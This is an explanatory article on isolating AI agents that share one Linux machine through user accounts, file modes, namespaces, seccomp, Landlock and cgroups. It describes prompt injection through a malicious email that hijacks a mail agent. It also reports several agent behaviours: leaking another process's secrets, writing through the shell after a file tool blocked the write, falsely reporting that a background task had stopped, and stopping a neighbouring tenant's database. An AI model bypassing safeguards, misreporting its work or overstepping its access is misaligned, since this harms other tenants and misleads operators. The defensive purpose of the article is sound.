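# Privilege separation for AI agents that share one machine

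## What is privilege separation, and why do agents on one machine need it?

Privilege separation divides a computer system into parts that each hold only the access they need, so that an attacker who takes over one part does not gain access to the rest. Programmers developed it for network services around 2000, when one bug in a login program could give a stranger control of an entire computer. It now also matters for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. One such tool is a shell, the text interface for typing commands to a computer. Several agents often run on one machine, sometimes for people who do not trust each other, and an agent that reads email or web pages may follow instructions that a stranger put in them.

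Suppose one machine runs three agents: a mail agent and a coding agent that belong to client 1, and a bookkeeping agent that belongs to client 2. The clients are tenants, meaning people or organisations whose agents and data must be inaccessible to other tenants. An attacker has used a malicious email to take over the mail agent and now controls how it uses its tools. Client 1's mail is probably already compromised. Whether the attacker can also reach client 1's source code and client 2's accounts depends on the machine's setup.

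### What the machine checks

Every agent runs as one or more processes. A process is a running program with its own memory. It cannot access the disk or the network directly. To open a file, connect to an address or stop another process, it has to make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which allows or refuses the call.

On Unix systems, including Linux, what a process may do depends mostly on which user account it runs under. A program can have its own account. The kernel identifies each account by a number, the user ID (UID), and a process running under one ordinary UID cannot normally control a process running under another. The superuser account is exempt from nearly all of these checks.

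A trust boundary is a line that requests can cross only after passing a check, because their sender might be hostile. In the example, one trust boundary lies between client 1 and client 2. Another, easier to overlook, lies within client 1's share of the machine, between the mail agent and the coding agent. The mail agent reads whatever strangers send it, and the coding agent can change client 1's software, so client 1 has good reason to keep the mail agent away from the coding agent.

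### Least privilege

Privilege separation is based on the principle of least privilege: every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder included it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as one of eight design principles for computers with many simultaneous users. Following it limits the damage from an accident or error, and leaves investigators fewer programs to check if somebody misuses a privilege.

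A neighbouring principle on their list, least common mechanism, bears just as directly on tenants. It tells designers to minimise whatever all users share and depend on, since every shared mechanism is a possible path for information between them. An operator could trim each agent's rights perfectly and still leave the agents a common folder through which everything leaks. (Their list also contains "separation of privilege", which despite the name is something else: a lock that needs two keys, held by different people, like a bank's safe-deposit box.)

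Saltzer and Schroeder sorted violations into three kinds: reading information without authority, changing it without authority, and preventing an authorised user from accessing it. The third is easy to forget when discussing secrets. If the mail agent stops the bookkeeping agent on the day taxes are due, client 2 has suffered an attack even if no data was read or changed.

### The OpenSSH design

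The best-known example of privilege separation comes from OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a computer over the Internet. In older versions, the process that handled a connection kept superuser rights throughout the connection. It needed them for a few jobs, such as creating a terminal for the user and proving the server's identity with a private key. But the rest of its code ran with the same rights, including the parts that read raw data from anyone who connected. A bug there could give a stranger superuser rights before they had typed a password.

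Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the process in two. A small privileged process, the monitor, starts an unprivileged child for each connection. The child first loses access to the file system except for an empty directory in which it can create nothing. Then it switches to a UID with no special rights. It starts reading from the network only after both steps, and from then on it handles all of the traffic.

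When the child needs something that requires privilege, it sends the monitor a short request over a private channel. The monitor keeps a table of the requests that are valid at each stage of the login. At the start, the child can request only a signature or the numbers used in the encryption handshake. After the handshake, it can request only a user name check, and then a password or key check. The monitor shuts down if it receives an invalid request. It also never gives the child secrets such as the server's private key. The child sends a value to be signed and gets the signature back.

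After a successful login, the child hands over its working data and exits, and the monitor starts a new process with the user's UID and ordinary rights. The new process still needs the monitor for the few privileged jobs that remain.

If an attacker exploits a bug to take complete control of the child before login, he can make any system call the child could make, but this gains him little. He cannot stop or inspect other processes, including the children that handle other connections. He has no files to read and nowhere to write any. He can still open network connections to services on the same machine, some of which may trust him because he is connecting from that machine. He may learn a little about the system, such as which processes are running. He can also try to use up processor time or keep starting new processes, so Provos and colleagues recommend limits on the child. If he takes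 over the process after login, he gets the access the logged-in user already had.

An attacker who takes over the monitor, by contrast, gets the private key, the password database, every user's files and every process on the machine, because the monitor runs as superuser. He can reach it from the child only through the request channel, by sending malformed requests and hoping for a mistake in the code that reads them, so the channel has to be narrow. The monitor was about 900 lines of code, few enough for a person to read closely.

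After the separation, 17,589 lines of OpenSSH's code ran without privilege and 8,391 ran with it, counting libraries. From this, Provos and colleagues estimated that two thirds of future bugs would no longer lead to superuser rights. They called the figure back-of-the-envelope, and it assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code. Their finding about real flaws is more persuasive: the new design would have contained all five of the security holes they examined, each of which had given attackers superuser rights, three without any login. One was in an outside compression library, where no audit of OpenSSH's own source could have found it, and some were still unknown when they built the separation. Logging in took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, a difference smaller than the spread of the measurements. OpenSSH has since made privilege separation mandatory.

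The analysis covers only five security holes, which the designers chose themselves, so it is weaker evidence than a trial. It also assumes that the kernel's system calls have no exploitable flaws, and the same assumption applies to any agents that share a kernel.

### What is different about agents

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The runtime, which is ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions, tool descriptions and the new request. The model then produces text. If that text has the form of a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, open a message or write a file, the runtime executes it and appends the result to the same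 running text, and the model continues from there.

When the mail agent opens a message, the sender's words are appended to the same stream as client 1's instructions, and current models cannot reliably tell material to work on from orders to follow. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent follows them. Processors have long had a hardware guard against a similar confusion, which marks areas of memory as data and prevents them from being run as code. Pirch and colleagues know of no equally firm guard for language models, and they conclude that designers should treat the model as a wholly untrusted component.

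An attacker therefore doesn't need a programming error, as they did to make the OpenSSH child do anything unusual. The mail agent can send files to a stranger while all of its software works as intended. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) call this "policy-level remote code execution" in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. The term fits, but their catalogue of threats is weak evidence of how common any threat is, because they drafted it with generative AI and had an expert review it.

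Agents also run code that nobody has seen before. OpenSSH's designers could write a table of valid requests because they knew what a login involves. A coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and writes another, so nobody can list in advance every operation it will legitimately need. The boundary therefore has to go around the whole agent and hold for any code that runs inside.

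The OpenSSH child did useful work with almost no rights, but a mail agent needs access to the mail to be useful. It resembles the OpenSSH process after login, which has all of its user's rights. If an attacker hijacks client 1's mail agent, separation can keep the attacker from client 2's accounts and from the coding agent, but it cannot protect the mail that the agent was entitled to read.

Agents' own software has so far done a poor job of enforcing the boundary. Pirch and colleagues attacked four popular open-source agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw), and in each one a person who was allowed to talk to the agent could extract data from another user's sessions. They used recommended default settings where possible and counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three attempts. When they repeated the test on IronClaw with a different model, GPT-5.5, the attack failed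 within their budget. The users in these tests shared a single agent, which is a closer arrangement than sharing a machine, but the researchers' explanation applies to both. In many such agents, the model, tools, memory and file access all sit in one trust domain, so a check on file access runs at the same privilege level as the input it is meant to guard against. A kernel enforces its checks from outside the agent, so text that persuades the model does not affect them.

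In this field, "privilege separation" also means dividing roles between models, so that one reads untrusted text and another chooses the actions. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes this approach, which an operator can combine with separation by the operating system.

### Three sources of harm

The mail agent is an injected agent. It has read hostile text, and its owner is innocent and probably unaware. Its neighbours on the machine may also face a hostile tenant, a paying customer who deliberately turns his agent against the others. Saltzer and Schroeder considered it the biggest complication of a shared computer that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user.

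An agent can also overstep while pursuing its task, without any attacker involved. Client 1 might tell the coding agent to get a web server running. The agent finds another process using the network port it needs and stops that process, which is the bookkeeping agent's database. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a call for comments by the US standards agency, has a separate category for uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, availability or integrity. It also lists models with deliberately planted backdoors. These pose much the same threat to the other agents on the machine as an injected agent does, except that their malicious instructions were planted before installation.

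The distinction matters because some defences address only one source. A filter that searches incoming mail for malicious instructions may help against injection, but it does nothing about the coding agent above, since there was no malicious text to find. A kernel that forbids one account to stop another account's processes forbids it in all three cases, because the check does not depend on motive. The hostile tenant is harder to defend against than the other two, because he can prepare for weeks, run any program he likes and look for flaws in the kernel itself.

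NIST lists least privilege among the mitigations that organisations have begun to apply. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report that respondents widely agreed that established computer security principles remain relevant to agents but need adapting.

### Six kinds of access

Suppose, as the worst case, that all three agents run under one user account. The kernel then treats them as the same user, so it allows the mail agent almost anything it allows the bookkeeping agent. The attacker can try to gain six kinds of access.

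| Kind of access | What the hijacked mail agent might attempt |
|---|---|
| Reading files | Open client 2's ledgers or the coding agent's source code |
| Inspecting or stopping processes | Look into the bookkeeping agent's memory, or shut the agent down halfway through a job |
| Connecting to local services | Query a database that accepts any connection from the same machine |
| Altering saved state | Plant a false note in the coding agent's memory file |
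| Using credentials | Log in to an outside service with the bookkeeping agent's password |
| Exhausting shared resources | Fill the disk, or occupy the processor until the other agents stall |

Four of the six were already on Provos and colleagues' list for an attacker who controls the child: files, other processes, local connections and resource exhaustion. The other two, saved state and credentials, matter more for agents. The OpenSSH child kept nothing on disk and never held the private key. The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied keep their memory in text files between sessions, and malicious text that gets into those files can steer the agent long after the original email is gone. Agents also need passwords and access keys for the services they use. An attacker who copies the bookkeeping agent's password can use it from any other computer, and no setting on the shared machine will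 stop him.

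## What does giving each agent its own user account prevent?

When all three agents run under one account, the hijacked mail agent can get the bookkeeping agent's password without bypassing any protection. The agents have the same UID, and the kernel decides most requests by comparing UIDs. This includes requests to open a file, inspect another process, or send another process a signal, which is a short message that can make the receiver stop.

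When agents share one user account, that account owns every file they create. If the bookkeeping agent can open client 2's ledgers as their owner, so can the mail agent, and no permission setting can allow one and block the other. Locking the ledgers does not help, because either agent can unlock the files.

Running processes are just as exposed. Each process starts with a list of named values called its environment, which operators often use to give a program its passwords and access keys. Linux presents this list as a file that other processes with the same UID can normally read. Processes with the same UID can also stop each other. A single system call can signal every process the caller has permission to signal, so one careless command from the coding agent could shut down all three agents.

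### Reading a neighbour's secrets

Agent software could in principle add its own protection. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked three command-line coding agents: Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0. All three used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol.

In the first test, a script replaced the model and used each product's own tools to read the environment of another process under the same user. It succeeded in all three products. In the second test, the real model was asked five times per product to read a secret from such an environment. Codex CLI's agent printed the secret in all five runs, Claude Code's in four and Gemini CLI's in none. Gemini CLI's agent masked the secret before printing it, but it could have shown the secret, since nothing in the product blocked the read.

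The 9 of 15 result does not estimate how often a hijacked agent would leak a password, because the researchers made the request themselves and ran each product only five times. Every product used the same model, so the differences between them probably come from the instructions and tools each one supplies, as Li and colleagues suggest for a similar gap in another of their experiments. The scripted result is more important, because an attacker who controls the mail agent can have it run a program, which will not mask anything.

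When agents share an account, keeping a password out of the environment does little to protect it. The environment records only the values a process had when it started, so a password that the bookkeeping agent loads later from a configuration file never appears there. But the mail agent can still open the configuration file.

Checks inside the agent's tools have a similar weakness. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project directory even with approval prompts switched off, but a shell command could still write there. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell, four times after the file tool had blocked it.

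NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that an application can examine a tool call before it starts but cannot see or control what the resulting process does next, while operating system controls cover every process, however it started. The guidance recommends running agent tools under their own user where possible, but does not include this among its mandatory controls, which restrict network traffic and file writes.

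### How the kernel checks a file

With separate accounts, the mail agent might run as UID 1001, the coding agent as 1002 and the bookkeeping agent as 1003. Every process that an agent starts inherits its UID, so the same rules apply to its shell commands and to any program it writes and runs.

A file on Linux has an owner, a group and nine permission bits. Three bits allow the owner to read, write and execute the file, three do the same for the group, and three for everyone else, a class that Unix calls "others". A group is a named set of accounts, and one process can belong to several. The Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)* page describes the check:

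1. If the process's UID is the owner's, the kernel uses the owner's bits.
2. If it is not, but the process belongs to the file's group, the kernel uses the group's bits.
3. If neither holds, the kernel uses the bits for others.

Administrators write each set of three bits as one digit, adding 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute. In mode 0644, the owner has 6 (read and write), while the group and others have 4 (read only). In mode 0600, the owner can read and write, and the group and others have no permissions. The leading digit is for a few special settings.

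A process needs the execute bit, which grants search permission, on a directory to reach anything inside it. The kernel checks this permission on every directory along the path before it gets to the file. Other ordinary accounts therefore can't reach anything below a directory with mode 0700, whatever the modes of the files.

A new file's mode depends partly on the umask, a per-process setting that lists the permission bits to remove. Programs usually specify mode 0666 for a new file and 0777 for a new directory. A umask of 022, a common default, removes write permission for group and others, leaving 0644 and 0755. A umask of 077 removes all permissions for group and others, leaving 0600 and 0700.

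Suppose the bookkeeping agent saves a ledger in its own directory, and the two agents have no group in common.

| Mode of the directory | Mode of the ledger | How this comes about | Can the mail agent read the ledger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0755 | 0644 | umask 022 | Yes |
| 0755 | 0600 | umask 022, but the program asked for a private file | No, but it can see the file's name and size |
| 0700 | 0644 | umask 022, and the operator closed the directory | No, the kernel refuses at the directory |
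| 0700 | 0600 | umask 077 | No |

The setup in the first row looks safer than it is. The agents run under separate user accounts, but client 2's ledger is as readable as before. The mail agent can no longer change the ledger, but an attacker who wants to steal the data in it only has to copy it.

The third row is safe as long as the ledger stays where it is. If the bookkeeping agent copies it into a folder that everyone can enter, the copy will normally have mode 0644 too, so the mail agent can read it. With a umask of 077, the copy would be private in any folder. It is best to use both a closed directory and a strict umask, since each protects against some mistakes with the other.

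A umask affects only new files, so an operator who moves three agents out of one account has to change the owners and modes of the old files. The operator also has to restart the agents, because a running process keeps its old UID. The kernel checks permissions when a process opens a file, so a process that already has the ledger open keeps its access after the mode changes.

Some software sets strict file modes itself. OpenClaw, one of the agents that Pirch and colleagues attacked, can back up everything it stores for a tenant, including login secrets. It creates these archives with mode 0600, so other ordinary accounts can't read them. Any agent running under the account that owns them still could.

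### Inspecting and stopping processes

Linux has two levels of access to another process. The lower lets a process read things like the other's environment, and the higher lets it attach to the other process, as a debugger does, and change its memory. According to the Linux manual's *ptrace(2)* page, both levels require the caller's user and group IDs to match the target's unless the caller holds a special privilege. The mail agent runs as UID 1001 and the bookkeeping agent as UID 1003, so the kernel refuses the mail agent both kinds of access to the bookkeeping agent.

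Many Linux systems also have a security module called Yama, which by default lets a process attach only to its own descendants. Even under one account, this stops the mail agent from attaching to the bookkeeping agent and altering its memory. But Yama doesn't restrict the lower level of access, which is enough to read another process's environment, so passwords stored there stay exposed until the agents have different UIDs.

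The rule for signals is simpler. According to the Linux manual's *kill(2)* page, the sender's UID must equal the target's unless the sender is privileged. (Each process has several UIDs, but they differ only in special cases.) So when the coding agent finds client 2's database occupying its network port, the kernel will block any signal the agent sends to stop the database.

Separate accounts also help an operator clean up leftover processes. When Li and colleagues told Claude Code to stop a background task, it reported success, but the task's process kept running. Such a process keeps its agent's UID, so the operator can tell which agent started it and stop it. Under a shared account, it looks the same as a process that another agent still needs.

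Even with separate user accounts, every account on a Linux machine can by default list the running processes and see the commands that started them. If an operator includes the bookkeeping agent's password in the command that starts it, the mail agent can read the password.

### What weakens the separation

The most thorough way to undo these protections is to give an agent superuser rights. Few operators would run an agent as superuser outright, but many might give it sudo, a command that runs other commands as superuser, because a coding agent often has to install a compiler or repair a broken software package.

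Nagashima (2026), in *Coding Agents in KVM*, compares ways to confine coding agents and concludes that unrestricted sudo "defeats account-based separation". Without sudo, the agent needs a trusted administrator to make system changes. Nagashima avoids both problems by giving the agent full rights inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel.

A compromise is to allow sudo only for particular commands, which works if the agent cannot use them to start other programs or write files of its choosing. Package installers don't meet this condition because a package can contain scripts that the installer runs as superuser, so an agent that may install any package with sudo can in effect do anything.

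Shared groups can also expose files, and this is easier to miss. An operator might put all three accounts into one group to share a tool, and some systems put every new account into a common group anyway. The mail agent then gets the group's permissions on any file that belongs to that group. If a ledger has mode 0640, every member of its group can read it, even though accounts outside the group have no access. The operator therefore has to check each agent's groups as well as the file modes.

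In a world-writable directory, every account can create files and can also delete or rename any file there, because that permission comes from the directory, not from the file's own mode. If the bookkeeping agent keeps its ledger in such a directory, the mail agent can delete the ledger, even without permission to read it, and put a false one in its place.

Linux reduces this danger in the standard directory for temporary files with a setting called the sticky bit. Only a file's owner, the directory's owner or the superuser can then remove or rename the file. The mail agent can still create a file there before the bookkeeping agent does, under a name that the bookkeeping agent will look for. Each agent should therefore have a private directory for its temporary files.

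### VOLTTRON's agent isolation mode

VOLTTRON, an open-source platform for monitoring and controlling buildings and electrical equipment, can automatically create a user account for each agent. Its agents are conventional programs, not language models, but the kernel applies the same rules to both.

When an operator installs an agent, VOLTTRON's *Agent Isolation Mode* creates a Unix user for it. The platform runs the agent as that user and saves the username to a file so that the agent keeps the same account after a restart. When the operator uninstalls the agent, the platform deletes the user and the agent's installation directory.

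Within VOLTTRON's directory tree, an agent can write only to its data directory. Other users have no access to files the platform creates unless VOLTTRON needs them to. All the agents run on one shared copy of Python, so the operator has to let their accounts read and execute it. The accounts don't need write access and shouldn't have it, because an agent that could change the shared copy could change what every other agent runs.

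The platform can run under an ordinary account, but it needs extra privilege to create users for the agents. An administrator grants this by running a setup script once as superuser. The script gives the platform's account sudo rights only to create and delete the agents' users and their group, and to run any command except sudo as one of those users.

The platform's account is still the most valuable target on the machine, because an attacker who takes it over can act as any agent and so gets every agent's files and passwords. Unlike an attacker who takes over OpenSSH's monitor, he would not automatically become superuser. What he could do beyond the agents depends on how tightly the sudo rules are written, so they are worth reading line by line.

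The mode also has practical drawbacks. VOLTTRON's developers had to change the component that stores measurements so that it creates its database in its own data directory by default. Operators have to make the same kind of change for any agent that writes elsewhere. Converting an existing installation means restarting the platform and all agents, and the conversion can't be undone.

Deleting an account also requires care. If an operator lets an agent keep its database outside the installation directory, that file can remain after the agent is removed. Linux records a file's owner as a numeric user ID (UID), so the file still belongs to the old UID. If the system later assigns that UID to a new agent's account, the new agent owns the old agent's data.

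### An account for each agent, tenant or gateway?

VOLTTRON gives each agent its own user account. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) instead describes a platform for scientific computing that runs all processes in a user's session, including agents, under that user's UID. An agent has no rights that the user lacks, and any job it submits to the computing cluster appears in the records as the user's job.

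Running each agent under its user's account keeps users apart and makes someone accountable for every job. It does not isolate one user's agents from each other or from the user's own files. In one deployment, the platform uses a separate home directory to avoid overwriting the user's existing settings for the same agent tools. This prevents accidents, but the kernel would still let a hijacked agent write to the user's real home directory because the agent runs under the user's UID.

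OpenClaw has a third unit, the gateway, which is a long-running process that receives messages, keeps conversation records and passes work to one or more agents. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* sets a rule of one trust boundary per gateway, meaning that only a single operator or a team whose members trust each other should use it. It advises operators to give each boundary its own user account, computer or rented virtual server.

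By default, any agent in an OpenClaw gateway that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can list, read and search every other agent's sessions, and can send those agents messages. OpenClaw does not accept vulnerability reports about this. An operator can restrict this access in the settings, but only the gateway enforces the restriction. The kernel will still let an agent with an unsandboxed shell open the gateway's files directly, because the agent runs under the gateway's account.

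OpenClaw's documentation excludes the arrangement that Pirch and colleagues attacked, in which people who do not trust each other share a gateway. That is a fair limit for a product to set, but it protects only operators who read it and run a second gateway.

OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* guide calls for one complete gateway per customer, or tenant, and warns against putting tenants who distrust each other into one process or user account. Fleet, an experimental tool, sets up each gateway in a container, a group of processes with its own view of files, processes and network. Fleet is meant to protect tenants from each other, but they all have to trust whoever runs the machine, because an administrator can read their data.

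Client 2 clearly needs its own gateway and account. Client 1's two agents also need separate gateways under separate accounts, because if they shared a gateway, the attacker who sent the malicious email could reach the source code. Sharing would satisfy the rule if everything belonging to one person counted as a single trust boundary, but here there is a boundary between the two agents.

Not every agent needs its own account. Two coding agents that work on the same files with the same passwords gain little from separate accounts, because an attacker who takes over one already has most of the access the other would give him. Separate accounts would only keep the agents from stopping each other's processes and show which agent did what. They also add administrative work. Client 1, for example, needs a way to read what both agents produce, and a careless solution, such as one big shared group,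 restores the exposure that separate accounts were meant to remove.

### Which kinds of access are closed

If each agent has its own account, a umask of 077, private directories and no sudo rights, the hijacked mail agent loses several of its six possible kinds of access to the other agents. This assumes the kernel has no exploitable flaw.

| Kind of access | With separate accounts | What the mail agent can still do |
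|---|---|---|
| Reading files | Closed | Read anything that others or a shared group may read |
| Inspecting or stopping processes | Closed | List processes and see the commands that started them |
| Connecting to local services | Open | Connect to any service that accepts connections from the same machine |
| Altering saved state | Closed for the other agents' private files | Change its own notes and anything in a shared folder |
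| Using credentials | Closed for passwords in private files and environments | Use its own passwords, and any that several agents share |
| Exhausting shared resources | Mostly open | Fill the disk, or take up memory and processor time |

Agents with separate accounts can still connect to each other's local services, because a network port has no owner or permission bits. If the bookkeeping agent's database accepts every connection from the same machine, the mail agent can query it and read the ledgers without opening a file. The operator can require a password, add firewall rules for each user, or replace the port with a Unix socket. A Unix socket appears in the file system, so the kernel checks file permissions before it lets a process connect.

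Giving each agent its own account makes it possible to limit the resources each one uses, but someone still has to set the limits. Linux can cap the number of processes a user may run, and many file systems can cap the disk space a user may fill. Without a disk cap, the mail agent can fill a disk that all three agents share, and the bookkeeping agent will then be unable to save the ledger.

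## What does a container per agent add?

With separate accounts, the hijacked mail agent can still list the other agents' processes, read any file whose permissions are too loose, and use up memory that all three agents need. Containers can close these gaps, but their processes still run on the host machine's kernel.

Programs such as Docker build containers from several Linux kernel features that also work on their own. Namespaces limit what a process can see. Capabilities, seccomp filters and Landlock limit what it can do, and control groups (cgroups) limit how much of the machine's resources it can use. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes building agent systems from such features. It recommends separate sandboxes for the part of an agent that runs the model and the part that executes tools, because the first may need stored memories but no network, while the second may need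 one network address and hardly any files.

### What the agent can see

A mount namespace gives its processes their own directory tree. The mail agent's tree would normally contain an image (a packaged set of system files and programs) and a folder for its own work. Client 2's ledgers are not in the tree, so if the mail agent tries to open one by its usual path, the kernel returns a "no such file" error, even if the ledger's mode lets every account on the host read it. Each container also has its own directory for temporary files, so the mail agent can't leave a file there for the bookkeeping agent.

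A process namespace numbers its processes from 1. Processes outside the namespace have no number in it, so the mail agent can't list them or name one in a request to inspect or stop it. It also can't see the commands that started them, or any passwords an operator included in those commands. Linux presents this information as files in a directory called `/proc`, so each container needs its own `/proc`. If an operator puts the host's `/proc` into the mail agent's container, the agent can see the whole list again. An administrator on the host still sees every process in every container.

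An inter-process communication namespace covers message queues and some kinds of shared memory, which several processes can read and write directly. Some databases use shared memory to coordinate their processes. These objects have owners and permission bits, as files do, so separate accounts already protect the private ones. Without the namespace, the mail agent could still list them and open any with loose permissions. In its own namespace, it finds only the objects its own processes created. This namespace doesn't cover Unix sockets, but the mount namespace hides the ones that appear as files.

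A network namespace does the same for network addresses and ports.

### UID 1000 in two containers

These namespaces protect the ledger only while it isn't visible from other agents' containers. If an operator mounts the same folder in two containers, or a process escapes its container, access depends on UIDs again. Containers can then protect less than separate accounts do, because many images come with one ordinary user, usually with UID 1000. Without user namespaces, the kernel treats UID 1000 in the mail agent's container, in the bookkeeping agent's container and on the host as the same user. On the host, that is often the account of whoever installed the system.

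A user namespace gives a container its own set of UIDs and a table that translates them into the host's. Each line of the table has three numbers, as Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)* explains: the first UID inside, the first UID outside, and the length of the range. Suppose the mail agent's container has the line `0 100000 65536` and the bookkeeping agent's has `0 165536 65536`. To translate UID 1000, the kernel takes its distance from the start of the inside range and adds that to the start of the outside range:

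- Mail agent: 100000 + (1000 − 0) = 101000
- Bookkeeping agent: 165536 + (1000 − 0) = 166536

The coding agent's range could start at 231072, which would make its UID 1000 host user 232072. The mail agent's range ends at 165535, so the two ranges wouldn't overlap.

| | No user namespaces | Separate ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Host UID of the mail agent | 1000 | 101000 |
| Host UID of the bookkeeping agent | 1000 | 166536 |
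| Can the mail agent open a ledger with mode 0600 in a shared folder? | Yes, as its owner | No |
| What can a mail agent process do if it leaves its container? | Act as the bookkeeping agent's user, and as host user 1000 | Use the mail agent's own files, and any that every account may use |
| What if that process was superuser in its container? | It is superuser on the host, with whatever capabilities it still holds | It is host user 100000, with no special rights |

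The shared folder works this way because the kernel translates a process's UID into the host's before it checks a file's permissions. It also records the translated UID as the owner of any new file. The bookkeeping agent's ledger therefore belongs to host user 166536. The mail agent runs as host user 101000, so the kernel applies the permission bits for others. With mode 0644, the mail agent could still read the ledger, so a strict umask remains useful. Separate UID ranges also make it harder for agents to share files when they are supposed to. Client 1's two agents would need permissions that let one use what the other writes.

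The last two rows of the table assume that the process keeps its UID when it escapes the container. An attacker who has taken over the kernel can choose any UID.

The mail agent can't give itself a range of UIDs that includes the bookkeeping agent's. An unprivileged process that creates a user namespace may map only its own UID into it, and mapping a range requires a privilege on the host. Container software gets its ranges from a file that an administrator controls.

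Turning on UID translation does not necessarily separate the agents. Docker's setting for it applies one range of host UIDs to all the containers that a single Docker service runs with translation on. In the example in Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace*, that range starts at 231072. The translation protects the host, because the superuser in a container becomes an ordinary host user. But UID 1000 in every container becomes host user 232072, so the mail agent and the bookkeeping agent are the same user again.

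Rootless containers, which an ordinary account can start without superuser rights, can avoid this. According to Red Hat's *Understanding user namespaces with rootless containers*, an administrator assigns a range of UIDs to a host account, and that account's containers use UIDs from that range. If each agent's containers run under a separate host account, each agent can have its own range. This setup adds containers while keeping the separate accounts.

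### What the agent can do

Linux divides the superuser's rights into about forty capabilities. One allows a process to set the clock, another to load code into the kernel, another to create device files. An administrator can remove any of them from a container.

A capability that a process holds only inside a user namespace applies only to resources that belong to that namespace. The superuser in a container with its own user namespace can change the container's host name, but it can't load code into the kernel, create device files or change the clock, which all containers share.

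Removing all capabilities from the mail agent's container limits what an attacker can gain by running a program that starts with more rights than its caller, such as sudo. An ordinary user normally holds no capabilities, but a process that becomes superuser through such a program could gain them. If the container software has removed them all, even a superuser process inside the container has none. A related setting, no-new-privileges, stops a process and its descendants from gaining rights by starting such a program.

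Seccomp limits the system calls a process can make. The process, or the software that starts it, installs a filter that allows or refuses each kind of call, and every program the process starts inherits the filter. The mail agent doesn't need to load kernel code or attach a debugger to another process, so its filter can refuse those calls. This also leaves an attacker fewer parts of the kernel to search for flaws. But a filter can check only the raw numbers that a process passes to the kernel. For a file name, that number is the memory address of the name, so a filter can block a process from opening any file at all but can't block only one particular file.

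A process can use Landlock to restrict which files and directories it and everything it starts can access. It needs no special rights to do this and can't lift the restriction later. The mail agent might be allowed to read the system's programs and write to its own folder, but the kernel would block it from opening anything else. The ledger would still be in the agent's directory tree, whereas a mount namespace could leave it out. Later versions of Landlock added rules for some network ports, and then for signals and for Unix sockets that don't appear as files.

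Seccomp and Landlock can provide some protection without a container and add a second check within one. If an operator puts the wrong folder into the mail agent's container, a Landlock rule can still block the agent's access to that folder.

### What the agent can use up

Cgroups limit processor time, memory, the number of processes, and how fast processes read and write the disk. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* suggests putting each agent, or each class of agents, into its own cgroup.

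Without a memory limit, the mail agent could fill the machine's memory. The kernel would then stop some process to free memory, and that process might be client 2's bookkeeping agent. With a memory limit on the mail agent's cgroup, the kernel looks inside that cgroup for a process to stop. Limits on processor time and the number of processes keep the attacker from stalling the other agents by starting endless work.

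Cgroups don't limit disk space, so an operator still needs a disk quota or a separate storage volume for each agent. The operator also needs to consider the agents' memory limits together, because three agents that may each use half of the memory can run out of it.

### OpenClaw, OpenShell and Sandlock

By default, an OpenClaw container has no network, a read-only system directory and no capabilities, and its processes run as an ordinary user. OpenClaw's *Docker backend* adds no-new-privileges. Each agent gets its own container and folder, unless the operator chooses one container per session or a single shared one. The agent's regular workspace is not in the container by default.

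These settings apply only after an operator turns sandboxing on. Until then, according to OpenClaw, commands run directly on the host without requiring approval. Even with sandboxing on, only the tools run in the container. The gateway and its credentials stay outside it, and an operator can allow selected commands to run outside it too.

This arrangement stops a hijacked mail agent from opening the gateway's password file with a shell command run in the container. But the agent's model can still call any tool that the gateway handles itself. The sample settings in OpenClaw's *Configuration* let sandboxed agents use tools that list sessions and send messages to them, and the container doesn't restrict those calls.

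The same sample settings run the container's processes as user 1000 and group 1000. *OpenClaw Sandbox Example*, from Agent Sandbox, a project for running agents on Kubernetes clusters, uses the same IDs but adds gVisor, which handles most system calls in place of the host's kernel. Under an ordinary Docker service without UID translation, every OpenClaw agent with these settings runs as user 1000 on the host. The agents can't see each other's files, so the shared ID is harmless until an operator gives two of them the same folder or a process escapes its container.

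OpenClaw's documentation is inconsistent about how much protection this provides. *Sandboxing* calls it "not a perfect security boundary", while *Agent sandbox* describes "a hard wall around untrusted or multi-tenant agent sessions". The first description is more accurate and fits OpenClaw's rule that people who don't trust each other should not share a gateway.

OpenShell, NVIDIA's system for running agents in sandboxes, combines more of the kernel's features by default. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to isolate parallel AI agents* (2026) describes giving each sandbox a container with its own network namespace, Landlock rules, seccomp filter and unprivileged user. The network rules refuse every connection the operator hasn't allowed. OpenShell also gives each sandbox its own credentials and removes them when the operator deletes the sandbox. An agent would have to get past both the container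 and the Landlock rules to reach another agent's files.

NVIDIA's page is promotional and reports no tests. NVIDIA claims that privilege escalation offers no path from one container to another. No design on a shared kernel can promise that, because one kernel flaw could provide such a path. OpenClaw can use OpenShell in place of Docker.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) confines single commands instead of whole agents. A coding agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, many of them involving code that no person has read, and starting a new container for each one would be slow. On Wang and Zheng's workstation, a trivial command took about 6 milliseconds under Sandlock and roughly 44 times as long under Docker.

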